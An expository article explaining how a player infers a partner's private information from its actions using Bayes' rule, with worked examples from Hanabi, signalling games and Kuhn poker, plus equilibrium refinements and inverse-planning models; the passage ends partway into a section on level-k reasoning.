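# Bayesian action inference in multi-agent games: what a partner's action reveals about its private information

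## Private information, actions and beliefs in a game

Bayesian action inference is a method for working out what another player knows from what that player does. An observer asks how probable the action would have been under each thing the other player might know, then shifts belief towards the possibilities that make the action probable. Game theorists study this reasoning in games where players hold different information, as do researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several software agents by trial and error in a shared environment.

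People reason this way outside games too. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) describes a driver who approaches a line of stopped cars and cannot see the road in front of them. The driver can still infer that a pedestrian is crossing, because that would explain why the others stopped. This inference assumes that the other drivers brake for a reason. If they braked at random, the stopped cars would not be evidence of a pedestrian. In a game, the corresponding assumption is the partner model, which is the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that the observer assumes the other player is following.

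### Private information and types

Private information is whatever one player knows and another does not, such as a poker player's face-down cards or a firm's production costs. The standard treatment comes from the economist John Harsanyi, whose *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967) considers two firms that compete on price without knowing each other's costs. Firm 1's best price depends on what it expects firm 2's costs to be. But firm 2's price depends on what it expects firm 1's costs to be, so firm 1 also needs an expectation about that expectation, and so on without end. Harsanyi thought this regress was the main reason the theory of such games had made so little progress.

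Harsanyi solved this by rewriting the game so that it begins with a lottery. The draw fixes each firm's costs and finances, and also how much each firm finds out about the other. Both firms know the odds, but each sees only its own part of the result, which Harsanyi calls its information vector and which determines its "type". Firm 1 then needs only the conditional probability of each type of the other firm, given its own type, rather than an endless series of expectations about each other's expectations.

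Harsanyi's rewriting of the game works neatly only if the players' beliefs could all have come from one shared lottery, and he treats other cases as an extension. This condition is easy to accept for a card game, because the shuffle is the lottery and everyone knows which cards are in the deck.

### Histories, policies and beliefs

A type fixed at the start is enough to model a game in which each player moves once. In a longer game, players gain private information as they draw cards and watch one another, and the model has to include these changes. A cooperative game, where all players receive the same reward, is usually modelled as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each step, every player receives an observation that shows part of the game's current state, then chooses an action. The players' actions move the game to a new state, possibly with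 an element of chance, and yield the shared reward. The process is "decentralised" because each player must choose actions using only their own observations.

The rest of the vocabulary fits on one line, in the notation of Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*:

$$\tau^i_t = (o^i_1, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o^i_t), \qquad \pi^i(a \mid \tau^i_t), \qquad \mathcal{B}_\pi(\tau_t \mid \tau^i_t) = P(\tau_t \mid \tau^i_t, \pi)$$

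The first expression is player *i*'s action-observation history, which is everything that player has seen and done up to time *t*. The policy $\pi^i$ gives the probability of each action *a* for every history the player might have. The belief $\mathcal{B}_\pi$ is a probability distribution over $\tau_t$, the true course of the game so far, including the parts player *i* could not see.

The subscript on the belief matters because two players in the same seat with the same history may assume different things about how their partner has been playing, and so reach different beliefs about the cards they cannot see. They may then rate the same move differently. Hu and colleagues state formally that, from one player's history alone, the value of continuing with a given policy is not well defined until one also specifies which policy led there.

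Players can infer a partner's private information from its actions only if they can see those actions. Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, build this into the model by including each player's last action in what the others observe next, and note that actions are also observable in board games and road traffic.

It also helps to separate observations that everyone shares from those that only one player receives. In *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making*, Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues (2019) count information as public when each player gets it in a way that makes it obvious the others have it too, such as a card laid face up on the table. Two people can both know a fact that isn't public. For example, a traveller may know that a friend would gladly collect them from the airport, and the friend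 may know that the traveller would like a lift, but if they have never talked about it, the traveller should probably take a taxi.

### Two-player Hanabi

Many experiments on action inference use Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Two players try to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. For each colour, the 50-card deck has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. Each player holds five cards facing outward, so only the partner can see them.

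A turn consists of one action, and there are 20 kinds:

- play one of the five cards in hand (5 actions);
- discard one of them (5 actions);
- name a colour and point out every card of that colour in the partner's hand (5 actions);
- name a rank and point out every card of that rank (5 actions).

The last two kinds are hints, and a hint must match at least one card. Each hint uses one of the eight hint tokens that the team shares. Discarding a card or completing a stack returns one token, but the team can never have more than eight. A card is playable if it is the next one its stack needs. If a player plays any other card, it goes to the discard pile and the team loses one of its three lives. After a play or a discard, the player draws a new card, and once the deck is empty, each player takes one last turn. Each card on the stacks is worth one point, for a maximum of 25.

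Bard and colleagues calculate that the rules allow a team at most 29 hints in a game: the eight it starts with, four from completed stacks and 17 from discards. That is too few to tell players both the colour and the rank of all 25 cards they need to play. Discarding to earn more hints is risky, because a team that throws away the only 5 of a colour, or both copies of a 2, can no longer finish that stack. Good players therefore have to act on cards they have only partly identified.

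In Hanabi, your partner sees your cards but not their own, whereas a poker player hides their own cards and opponents try to guess them from the bets. Your current hand is the only information behind your partner's actions that you lack, because you can both see the stacks, discards, tokens and all past hints and moves. So asking what your partner must have known to act as they did amounts to asking which cards you hold.

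This also keeps the problem manageable. Foerster, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, count about 6.2 × 10¹³ possible pairs of hands at the start of a two-player game. A player who can see the partner's hand has fewer than 25⁵ (about 9.8 million) possibilities to consider for their own, and each hint and visible card reduces that number further.

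### What a single hint conveys

Suppose the only red card in view is a 1 on the table. Your partner spends a token to tell you that your third card is red.

The rules guarantee that your third card is red and the other four are not, because a hint must point out every match. Nine red cards remain unseen: two 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and a 5. Only a red 2 is playable, so the chance that your third card is playable is 2 in 9, or about 22%. Many papers call this literal information in the hint grounded information. It holds whatever the partner's reasons were, and Foerster and colleagues observe that it would be just as useful coming from an agent that acts at random.

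But your partner could see that card, and chose this hint over naming the card's rank, pointing to a different card, or playing or discarding one of their own. If the two of you have agreed to name a colour only when the card is playable, the third card is the red 2 and you can play it safely. Without an agreement, you might still put the chance well above 22%, since people seldom use a scarce token for no reason. How far above depends on your model of how your partner chooses actions, which Bayes' rule uses to calculate the chance.

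In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) make the distinction exact by splitting each of the partner's actions into a choice (which colour or rank to name, or which card to play or discard) and the game's response (the cards the hint touches, or the card that turns up). They prove that the literal probability is correct whenever the partner's choice depends on the shuffle only through the response it produces, provided the shuffle was fair and you act only on what you have seen. A partner who picks one of your five cards at random and names its colour or its rank meets that condition, so the 2 in 9 is correct. A partner who picks at random among all legal hints does not quite meet it. Every hint must match at least one card, so the number of legal hints varies with your hand, and the choice unintentionally reveals a little information.

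The choice of hint can also inform a player about cards the hint doesn't touch. Bard and colleagues describe a four-player position in which one player holds two 1s, a playable red one and an unplayable yellow one. A teammate could point out both by saying "1", but says "red". The player can infer that the red card is playable, since there would be little reason to mention it otherwise. They may also infer that they hold another 1 that is unplayable, which would explain why the teammate didn't say "1".

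A partner's choice to play or discard a card also gives you information, as does the absence of a hint you expected. If your partner would normally warn you before you threw away an important card, their silence is some evidence that the card is safe to discard.

Partners who come to rely on such readings have a convention. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) follows the philosopher David Lewis in defining conventions as regularities that give an action a meaning beyond its direct effect. One example is "name a colour only if the card is playable". A team could equally well agree that a colour hint means "discard this" and play consistently.

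### Partners and scores

Because a convention works only among players who share it, researchers report self-play scores, for agents that trained together, separately from cross-play scores, for agents from independent training runs. Zero-shot coordination means cooperating with a partner met for the first time, with no joint training and no prior agreement on how to play. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) introduced this problem setting in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. They treat cross-play as a convenient stand-in for play with people, reasoning that an agent that cannot work with another agent trained by the same method is unlikely to work with a human.

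Comparing scores takes some care, because researchers disagree about what a team earns when it loses its third life. Under the published rules the game ends at once and the score is zero. Bard and colleagues follow that rule but note that much earlier research gave the team a point for every card it had played up to then. Fukushima and colleagues call the two methods strict and partial scoring. They agree on every game that does not end with a third mistake. Foerster and colleagues give averages under both for their own trained agent, the Bayesian Action Decoder, and for two hand-written programs:

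| Two-player agent | Partial scoring | Strict scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Action Decoder | 24.17 | 23.92 |
| FireFlower | 23.37 | 22.56 |
| SmartBot | 23.09 | 22.99 |

The differences are under a point, but they reverse the order of the two hand-written programs, with FireFlower ahead under partial scoring and SmartBot ahead under strict scoring.

How a bot is trained can decide the result when it plays with unfamiliar partners. In the other-play experiments, Hu and colleagues had 20 members of a board game club play one game with each of two trained bots, and let the teams keep their points after a third mistake. With the bot trained by ordinary self-play, 17 of the 20 games (85%) ended in a third mistake and would have scored zero under strict scoring.

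## How one observed action changes a belief

Bayes' rule combines your belief before an action with the probability, under your model of your partner, that they would take that action in each situation they might have been facing.

### The update for a single action

Let *x* stand for one thing your partner might be seeing, such as a red 2 in your hand. Before the action you give *x* a probability *P(x)*, the prior. The partner model gives $\pi(a \mid x)$, the probability that a partner who sees *x* takes action *a*. The product of the two is the probability that *x* is true and your partner does *a*:

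$$P(x, a) = \pi(a \mid x)\, P(x)$$

Once your partner has done *a*, you can drop every combination that involves a different action. The remaining products have the right proportions but add up to less than 1, so you divide each by their total:

$$P(x \mid a) = \frac{\pi(a \mid x)\, P(x)}{\sum_{x'} \pi(a \mid x')\, P(x')}$$

The new belief (the posterior) is proportional to the policy times the prior. The denominator is the probability you would have assigned to the action before seeing it.

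Suppose that one of your cards has a 0.3 chance of being playable. Your partner can see it, and your partner model is that they hint at it with probability 0.9 if it is playable and 0.2 if it is not. Suppose too that the literal information in the hint has no bearing on whether the card is playable, so that you can learn only from your partner's choice. The four products are:

| | Partner hints | Partner does not hint | Total |
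|---|---|---|---|
| Card is playable | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Card is not playable | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Total | 0.41 | 0.59 | 1.00 |

After a hint, only the first column matters, and your belief that the card is playable rises to 0.27/0.41, or 0.66. Without a hint, it falls to 0.03/0.59, or 0.05.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. The odds that the card is playable start at 3 to 7. A hint is 4.5 times as likely for a playable card as for an unplayable one, so the odds become 13.5 to 7, which is again a probability of 0.66. Silence is one eighth as likely for a playable card as for an unplayable one (0.1 against 0.8), so it shifts the odds by a larger factor than the hint does.

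The update depends only on the ratio of the action's probabilities under the two possibilities. A partner who rarely hints, with probability 0.09 or 0.02 depending on what you hold, would still raise your belief from 0.30 to the same 0.66 by hinting. Their silence would lower it only to 0.28, because they are usually silent whatever you hold.

### How many bits an action carries

Entropy measures the uncertainty in a belief, in bits:

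$$H = -\sum_x P(x) \log_2 P(x)$$

A belief held with certainty has zero entropy, and an even chance between two possibilities has one bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no question. In the example, your belief starts with 0.88 bits of entropy. Silence would lower that to 0.29 bits, and a hint would raise it to 0.93.

You have still learned something from the hint. At 0.3 you were fairly confident that the card was unplayable. At 0.66 you lean towards playable, but less strongly, because 0.66 is closer to an even chance. A particular action can raise entropy in this way, but on average over the actions your partner might take, the update never does. Here the average entropy afterwards is 0.41 × 0.93 + 0.59 × 0.29, or about 0.55 bits, so the partner's choice carries 0.88 − 0.55 = 0.33 bits on average. This average reduction is the mutual information between the action and the private information.

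To credit each action separately, you can measure how far it moved the belief instead of how uncertain the belief is afterward. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old belief to the new one, which cannot be negative. It is 0.39 bits for the hint and 0.29 bits for silence, and the weighted average is again 0.33 bits.

### Judging the action from the partner's seat

In a longer game the hidden thing is the whole course of play, including the cards dealt and everything each player has seen. Hu and Foerster write the update over complete histories. In the notation used above for histories and beliefs, with *i* for the observer and *j* for the partner, it is:

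$$P(\tau_t \mid \tau^i_t, a^j_t) = \frac{\pi^j\big(a^j_t \mid O(j, \tau_t)\big)\, \mathcal{B}(\tau_t)}{\sum_{\tau'_t} \pi^j\big(a^j_t \mid O(j, \tau'_t)\big)\, \mathcal{B}(\tau'_t)}$$

This again multiplies the policy by the prior, but adds the term $O(j, \tau_t)$. This term is the action-observation history that the partner would have if the game had gone as in $\tau_t$. The observer has to compute it separately for each candidate $\tau_t$, because the partner chose their action using what they could see, and that depends on which candidate is true.

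In Hanabi, you reconstruct your partner's view from your own by adding the hand you are testing, which your partner would see, and removing your partner's hand, which they cannot see. Your partner might discard a card they have had no hints about, even though you can see that it is playable. If you leave their hand in the view, a policy that never discards cards known to be playable will wrongly give that discard probability zero, whatever you hold.

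If two candidates look identical to the partner, any action the partner takes must have the same likelihood under both, so it cannot change the odds between them. For example, if two candidates differ only in the order of the undrawn cards, your partner's hint is not evidence for either one over the other.

The game's response to the action is evidence as well. Lerer, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games*, give both parts in one formula, which up to the normalising total is:

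$$\mathcal{B}^i(\tau_t) \propto \mathcal{B}^i(\tau_{t-1})\; \pi^j(a^j_t \mid \tau_{t-1})\; P(o^i_t \mid \tau_{t-1}, a^j_t)$$

The policy factor covers the partner's choice, and the last factor covers what the rules and the shuffle then show you. In the earlier example of the red third card, the last factor alone gives the literal 2 in 9 chance that the card is playable. If your partner would name the colour with probability 0.9 for a playable red card and 0.2 for an unplayable one, the odds rise from 2:7 to 9:7, and the chance rises from 22% to 56%.

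### Filters, pooling and separation

If the partner's policy is deterministic, each likelihood is either 1 or 0, so the observer keeps the candidates in which the partner would have taken the observed action and rules out the rest. The remaining candidates keep their relative odds. Lerer and colleagues illustrate this with a game that may be in one of three states. The partner plays A but would have played B in the middle state, so the observer rules out that state and keeps the other two.

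Their Hanabi program does the same on a larger scale. It lists every hand the player might hold, runs the partner's policy on each, and sets a hand's probability to zero if the policy outputs a move other than the one observed. This takes about two million policy evaluations per game. The method depends on the partner following the policy. Lerer and colleagues point out that if the partner departed from it on an earlier turn, the player's beliefs are incorrect from then on.

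In a signalling game, a sender with private information acts, and a receiver sees the action and responds. An equilibrium is a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy. Wolitzky (2024), in the MIT course slides *Lecture 3*, defines the two extremes. An equilibrium is pooling if all types of sender take the same action and separating if each type takes a different one.

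- Under pooling, every likelihood is equal and the receiver's belief stays at the prior. The action does not have to be predictable for this to happen. Hu and colleagues note that any policy that ignores private information leads to the same uninformative belief, even if it picks actions at random.
- Under separation, one action identifies the sender's type. If your partner hinted exactly when your card was playable, either choice would settle the matter and carry the full 0.88 bits.

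Wolitzky calls everything in between semi-separating, including a partner with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2. Full separation requires at least as many actions as types. A Hanabi player has 20 actions and may be looking at any of millions of hands, so no policy can separate them all. One choice among 20 actions can carry at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits.

The same game can have both pooling and separating equilibria. In the economist Michael Spence's model of education, which Wolitzky works through, suppose a worker's productivity is either 1 or 2. Employers pay a wage equal to the productivity they expect, and an amount *s* of education costs a worker *s* divided by productivity, so it costs productive workers less. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone whose education meets a threshold and 1 to everyone else. If the threshold is between 1 and 2, only productive workers find it worth meeting,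 and education reveals productivity exactly. But if employers ignore education, nobody has a reason to acquire any, and everyone earns a wage equal to average productivity. An employer therefore has to know which equilibrium the workers are playing to infer productivity from education.

### Several actions in a row

Each posterior can serve as the prior for the next action, so the likelihoods multiply:

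$$P(x \mid a_1, \ldots, a_n) \propto P(x) \prod_{k=1}^{n} \pi(a_k \mid x, h_k)$$

Here $h_k$ is everything that happened in public before the *k*-th action. Agents built on language models now use this recursion too. Bayes-BeliefAgent, the system in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026), starts from a prior based on counts and multiplies in one action likelihood per step while the partner is carrying out the same skill.

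Leaving out $h_k$ treats every action as an independent draw, which can make your belief badly wrong. Suppose your partner hints at the earlier card, which had a 0.3 chance of being playable, and does something else on the next turn. If you reuse the probabilities 0.9 and 0.2 for the second turn, the missing second hint divides the odds by eight, and your belief that the card is playable drops from 0.66 to 0.19. But a sensible partner who has just used a token on a hint will hardly ever use another to repeat it, whatever the card is. Their second action is therefore about equally likely whether or not the card is playable, and your belief should stay at about 0.66.

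The error can also inflate a belief. If a partner repeats hints out of habit, the repeats add no information, yet the shortcut raises the belief from 0.66 to 0.90 after the second hint and would raise it again with each further one.

To avoid this, Foerster and colleagues compute each new likelihood from the belief all players shared and the partial policy in use on that turn, then multiply it into the running product. Some conventions have meaning only because of earlier moves. Hu and colleagues describe one in which a player leaves a card unplayed after a hint that it was playable, to signal that something else is more urgent.

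### Actions the model rules out

If you use a filter and your partner makes a move that the assumed policy would not choose for any hand you could hold, every likelihood is zero. Bayes' rule then divides zero by zero, so the posterior is undefined.

A zero likelihood can permanently rule out the true card, even when other candidates survive. If your model assumes that your partner hints exactly when a card is playable, and they overlook a playable card, your belief in that card falls to zero. No later action can raise it, because zero times any likelihood is zero.

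A situation is off the equilibrium path if players never reach it when they all follow the expected policies. Such situations matter because players often stay on the path to avoid what others would conclude if they left it. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, therefore require an equilibrium to specify beliefs at every point where a player might have to move, including points off the path.

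Perfect Bayesian equilibrium is an older and less strict concept. In its basic form, as given in Manea's lecture notes *14.126 Game Theory* (2010), each player's policy must be optimal given their beliefs, and the beliefs must follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. After an action with probability zero, any belief is allowed. Economists differ on which further conditions to add, and Manea refers readers to *Perfect Bayesian equilibrium and sequential equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1991) for several versions.

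A standard example from In-Koo Cho and David Kreps shows how much this leaves open. A man orders breakfast in front of a bully. He is surly with probability 0.9 and wimpy with probability 0.1. He gains 1 from his favourite breakfast, which is beer if he is surly and quiche if he is wimpy, and loses 2 if the bully fights him. The bully wants to fight him only if he is wimpy.

In one equilibrium, both types order quiche. The bully learns nothing from the order, still thinks the man is probably surly, and leaves him alone. The surly man would rather have beer, but he orders quiche because the bully would fight a beer drinker at least half the time. The bully would do that only if he believed a beer drinker was at least as likely to be wimpy as surly. This belief is odd, since wimps dislike beer. But nobody orders beer in this equilibrium, so Bayes' rule doesn't restrict what the bully believes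 about a beer drinker.

### What the refinements add

Sequential equilibrium uses small mistakes to derive the beliefs that Bayes' rule leaves undefined. If every player takes every action with at least some tiny probability, Bayes' rule applies everywhere. The only beliefs allowed are those that can arise as a limit when the probability of mistakes shrinks to zero, a condition that Kreps and Wilson call consistency.

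Consistency rules out beliefs that treat a player's action as revealing something the player doesn't know. Manea's example is a player who cannot tell two positions apart and makes an unexpected move. Since the player is equally likely to slip in either position, an observer must assign the two positions the same relative odds as the player did before moving. Consistency also requires everyone to draw the same conclusion from the same unexpected move. Some economists find this hard to justify, because players have no obvious reason to share a theory about an event that none of them expected. Manea replies that equilibrium analysis already assumes players agree about one another's policies.

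*Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality* (Kreps and Ramey, 1987) showed that the limit can also produce beliefs that do not follow from applying Bayes' rule to any alternative policy the players might have been following. This contradicted Kreps and Wilson's claim that every belief produced by the limit could be explained this way.

Consistency does not rule out the quiche equilibrium, because it places no limit on how often one type makes mistakes relative to another. If the wimp orders beer by mistake *k* times as often as the surly man, the chance that a beer drinker is wimpy is 0.1*k*/(0.1*k* + 0.9). This reaches one half when *k* is 9, a ratio that consistency allows however rare the mistakes are.

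Cho and Kreps's intuitive criterion rules out the quiche equilibrium by considering which type could gain from the surprising move. As Wolitzky describes it, the test compares a type's equilibrium payoff with the best payoff that type could get from the surprising action if the receiver responds sensibly to some belief. If the equilibrium payoff is higher, the receiver should give that type probability zero. In the quiche equilibrium the wimp gets his favourite breakfast and no fight, which is worth 1. Beer could bring him at most 0, so the bully should conclude that a beer drinker is surly and not fight him. The surly man would then do better by ordering beer, so the equilibrium fails. The equilibrium in which both types drink beer passes the test, because quiche would identify the wimp and get him into a fight.

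In the education model with two types of worker, the criterion leaves one separating equilibrium, the one with the least education. With three or more types, it no longer singles out one equilibrium, and economists use stricter tests. Wolitzky also reports an objection, attributed to Joseph Stiglitz, that the criterion relies on an imagined speech in which the sender explains why only certain types would make this move. According to the objection, if players can make such speeches, the game should include them.

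### Mixing in a little noise

Programs that track beliefs usually avoid the problem by making sure that nothing has probability zero. Hu and Foerster write out the likelihood for a partner who follows a deterministic policy most of the time but picks a random action with probability ε, as agents do when they explore during training:

$$\pi^j(a \mid O(j, \tau)) = (1 - \epsilon)\, \mathbf{1}[a = a^*(\tau)] + \frac{\epsilon}{|A|}$$

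Here $a^*(\tau)$ is the action the policy would choose and $|A|$ is the number of actions. With 20 actions and ε = 0.1, the chosen action has probability 0.905 and each of the others 0.005. If the underlying policy is to hint exactly when your card is playable, a hint now raises your belief from 0.3 to 0.987 instead of to 1. An action the policy would never choose has probability 0.005 whatever you hold, so it leaves your belief at 0.3.

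Uniform noise therefore prevents a division by zero and also selects one of the many beliefs that perfect Bayesian equilibrium would allow, in which an inexplicable action leaves your belief unchanged. *Sequential Bayesian Learning with A Self-Interested Coordinator* (2023) makes the same assumption in a model where agents learn from their predecessors. When the numerator and denominator are both zero, the next agent replaces the predecessor's policy with a uniform one, since there is no reason to favour either action. Other kinds of noise lead to other conclusions. If you expect large mistakes to be rarer than small ones, a beer order is evidence that the man is surly, because a surly man gives up less by ordering it.

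Some games add real noise to players' actions. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) studies a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and flips each intended action with probability ε. When ε is 0.05, both players' intended actions are carried out in about 90% of rounds. If you were 95% sure that the other player meant to cooperate and then saw a defection, the chance that they intended it would be only one half, because an accidental defection was equally likely.

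The mixing can also happen after the update. Foerster and colleagues mixed 99% of the Bayesian belief with 1% of a belief based only on hints and card counts, and found that using 10% instead of 1% also worked. This keeps some probability on a card that the inference has wrongly excluded. The card's likelihood is still zero, however, so later actions cannot raise its probability above that small share.

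A fixed share takes no account of how surprising the action was. Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Inertial Updating*, describe a rule that does. It adds a second, backup prior to the main one before applying Bayes' rule, which gives

$$\mu_E = \alpha(E)\, \mathrm{BU}(\mu, E) + \big(1 - \alpha(E)\big)\, \mathrm{BU}(\rho, E), \qquad \alpha(E) = \frac{\mu(E)}{\mu(E) + \rho(E)}$$

where *E* is the observed event, μ the main prior, ρ the backup and BU the ordinary Bayesian update. The less probable the event was under the main prior, the more weight moves to the backup, and after an event the main prior excluded, the backup takes over entirely. Dominiak and colleagues also describe a stricter rule that uses the backup only after an event with probability zero. Under that rule, a one-in-a-million event still gets an ordinary update, while an impossible one replaces the prior completely.

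Dominiak and colleagues prove that their model is equivalent in behaviour to the economist Pietro Ortoleva's hypothesis-testing model. In Ortoleva's model, a person updates normally after expected news, but after unexpected news they discard their prior and choose a new one that best explains what happened. A player surprised by a partner's action might therefore replace their whole model of the partner.

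## Where the model of the partner's policy comes from

Bayes' rule shows an observer how to use a partner model, but the observer has to get the model from somewhere else. Take the card with a 0.3 chance of being playable again, and suppose your partner hints at it. What you should believe depends on which policy you think they follow:

| Partner model | Chance of a hint if playable | Chance of a hint if not | Belief after a hint | Belief after no hint |
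|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hints at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Usually hints at playable cards | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| Hints at playable cards and no others | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Usually hints to warn you against playing | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.66 |

The same hint is a good reason to play the card under one model and to keep it under another. The four models gave the hint similar probabilities (0.50, 0.41, 0.30 and 0.59), so it is only weak evidence about which model is right, and you need some other reason to prefer one.

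### Using the partner's actual policy

Agents that trained together can use the partner's actual policy. Both players often run the same neural network, so an observer can compute the likelihoods with its own copy, as the Hanabi search program of Lerer and colleagues does. People can be in a similar position if they agreed on conventions beforehand, or if an experimenter tells them the rule a computer player follows.

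The likelihoods are exact for that partner but may be useless for any other. If a bot learned in training that a hint means "play this", and a human partner hints as a warning, the bot's belief rises from 0.30 to 0.66 when it should fall to 0.05. If the bot's model of its partner were deterministic, the bot would become certain of the wrong answer. Even when agents train together, each change to the network changes the likelihoods, so a belief computed with an hour-old copy is slightly off.

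### Deriving the policy from equilibrium

An observer who has never met the other player can ask how that player would act if everyone played optimally against everyone else. In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, Kuhn solved a game small enough to show the whole calculation.

Two players each put 1 into the pot and draw a card from a deck of three: a jack, a queen and a king. The first player either bets 1 more or passes. After a bet, the second player either calls by matching it, in which case the higher card wins, or folds and loses the 1 already in the pot. (After a pass, the second player may bet instead, and the first player then calls or folds.)

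Suppose you are the second player, you hold the queen, and the first player bets. They have either the king or the jack. Let *x* be your probability that it is the king. Folding costs you 1. Calling wins 2 against the jack and loses 2 against the king, so it is worth

$$2(1 - x) - 2x = 2 - 4x$$

The two options are equally good when *x* is 3/4. If *x* were any higher, you would always fold, and the first player could profit by betting every jack, which would bring *x* back down. If it were lower, you would always call, and the first player would stop bluffing. In equilibrium *x* must therefore be exactly 3/4. Since you thought the jack and the king equally likely before the bet, the first player must bet the king three times as often as the jack:

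$$P(\text{king} \mid \text{bet}) = \frac{\tfrac12\gamma}{\tfrac12\gamma + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac{\gamma}{3}} = \frac34$$

Here γ is the probability of betting the king. You should then call with the queen one time in three, which makes the first player indifferent about bluffing with the jack. A bluff loses 2 if you have the king. If you have the queen, it loses 2 a third of the time and wins 1 otherwise, so it breaks even. The two cases are equally likely, so a bluff loses 1 on average, the same as passing with the jack.

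So the observer derived the likelihoods from the payoffs alone, without having seen the other player act before. Changing the payoffs changes the inference. Kuhn also solved the game for other stakes. If the bet is half the ante, the first player bluffs with a jack one fifth as often as they bet a king, so a first player who bets has a king with probability 5/6.

The payoffs don't determine a single policy, however. Kuhn found that γ can take any value from 0 to 1, as long as the first player bluffs a third as often and adjusts how often they call later on. Your belief after a bet is 3/4 in all of these solutions except γ = 0, where the first player never opens with a bet and Bayes' rule gives no answer if they do. Your belief after a pass depends on γ. If γ is 0, you learn nothing from a pass and the king still has probability 1/2, but if γ is 1, a pass rules the king out.

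In a two-player zero-sum game, this uncertainty does little harm. A second player who follows Kuhn's solution wins at least 1/18 per game on average whatever the first player does, so the 3/4 need not be accurate. Cooperative games lack this guarantee. In Hanabi, "a hint means play" and "a hint means discard" can both be equilibria, and a team does badly if its players follow different ones.

### Assuming the partner is roughly rational

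A less demanding assumption is that the partner tends to choose better actions over worse ones, with some mistakes. The usual formula makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its value:

$$\pi(a \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q(x, a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q(x, a')\big)}$$

*Q(x, a)* is the value of action *a* to a partner who sees *x*, and β sets how reliably they pick better actions. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best action. Large mistakes are rarer than small ones, which isn't true of the uniform noise described earlier.

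Suppose your partner is choosing between a hint and one other move, and the hint is worth half a point more than the other move if your card is playable and half a point less if it isn't. With your prior of 0.3, a hint raises your belief to 0.41 if β is 1, 0.66 if β is 3 and 0.98 if β is 10. You therefore need a value for β, and it has to match the scale of the payoffs, because doubling every value of *Q* has the same effect as doubling β.

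Psychologists call this approach inverse planning, following Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*. They treat an observer as someone who has a model of how people plan and runs it backwards, from the action to the thoughts behind it. A later version, by Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, infers what a person wanted, saw and believed all at once:

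$$P(B, D, P, S \mid A) \propto P(A \mid B_1, D)\; P(B_1 \mid P, B_0)\; P(P \mid S)\; P(B_0, D, S)$$

Read from right to left, the factors describe a person who starts with some beliefs $B_0$ and desires *D* in a situation *S*, perceives part of the situation (*P*), revises their beliefs to $B_1$, and takes an action *A*. The noisy-choice formula gives the factor for the action.

In the first experiment, 16 people watched animations of a hungry student looking for lunch on a campus with two parking spots for food trucks, one of them hidden behind a building. They rated how much he liked each truck and what he first believed about the hidden spot. In one animation, the student walks past a Korean truck, looks round the corner, sees a Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. Viewers concluded that he liked Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck in the hidden spot,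 though it never appears.

The second experiment tested inferences about private information directly. The 176 participants saw a walker's path and had to work out where three food carts stood. They knew that he preferred cart A to B and B to C, and that A or B might be closed. Suppose he can see the north spot, walks west, then returns to the north without checking the east. He would not have left the north if an open cart A stood there, and he would have checked the east if A could still be there. The most likely explanation is that A is in the west and closed, B is in the north, and C is in the east, and most participants gave that answer.

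Baker and colleagues compared people's average ratings with the predictions of the full model and three simpler ones. These are the correlations, computed on scenarios that they had not used for fitting:

| Model | What he wanted | What he believed | Where the carts were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Walker already knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
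| Direction of movement only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Dropping the walker's limited view or the penalty for walking from the full model made its predictions much worse, especially for beliefs. The movement model predicted beliefs as well as the full model did, but it needed ten fitted weights in the first experiment and 48 in the second, and its belief predictions mostly fell into two clusters.

The results are good evidence of how people read a stranger's movements, but weaker evidence that those readings are correct. The walker was an animation, so there were no real beliefs to check the answers against, and the researchers chose β to match the viewers' judgements (2.5 in the first experiment and 1.5 in the second). They also left out five of the 78 scenarios in the first experiment because the path made no sense for a rational walker. Baker and colleagues say that people may overestimate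 how rational others are.

Modeling the partner's policy is harder when the action is a message. The student isn't trying to communicate, so the value of his route doesn't depend on who is watching. But the value of a Hanabi hint depends on what you will do with it, which depends on what you infer from it, which depends on your model of why your partner gave it. Your partner therefore needs a model of you to calculate *Q*. Equilibrium handles this circularity by requiring the players' policies and their models of each other to be consistent. Another approach is to assume that people reason through only a few rounds of it.

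### Assuming a fixed number of steps

Level-k models start from a simple level-0 player, who might choose at random. A level-1 player responds optimally to level 0, and a level-2 player responds optimally to level 1. In general, a level-k player assumes its partner follows the level k−1 policy.

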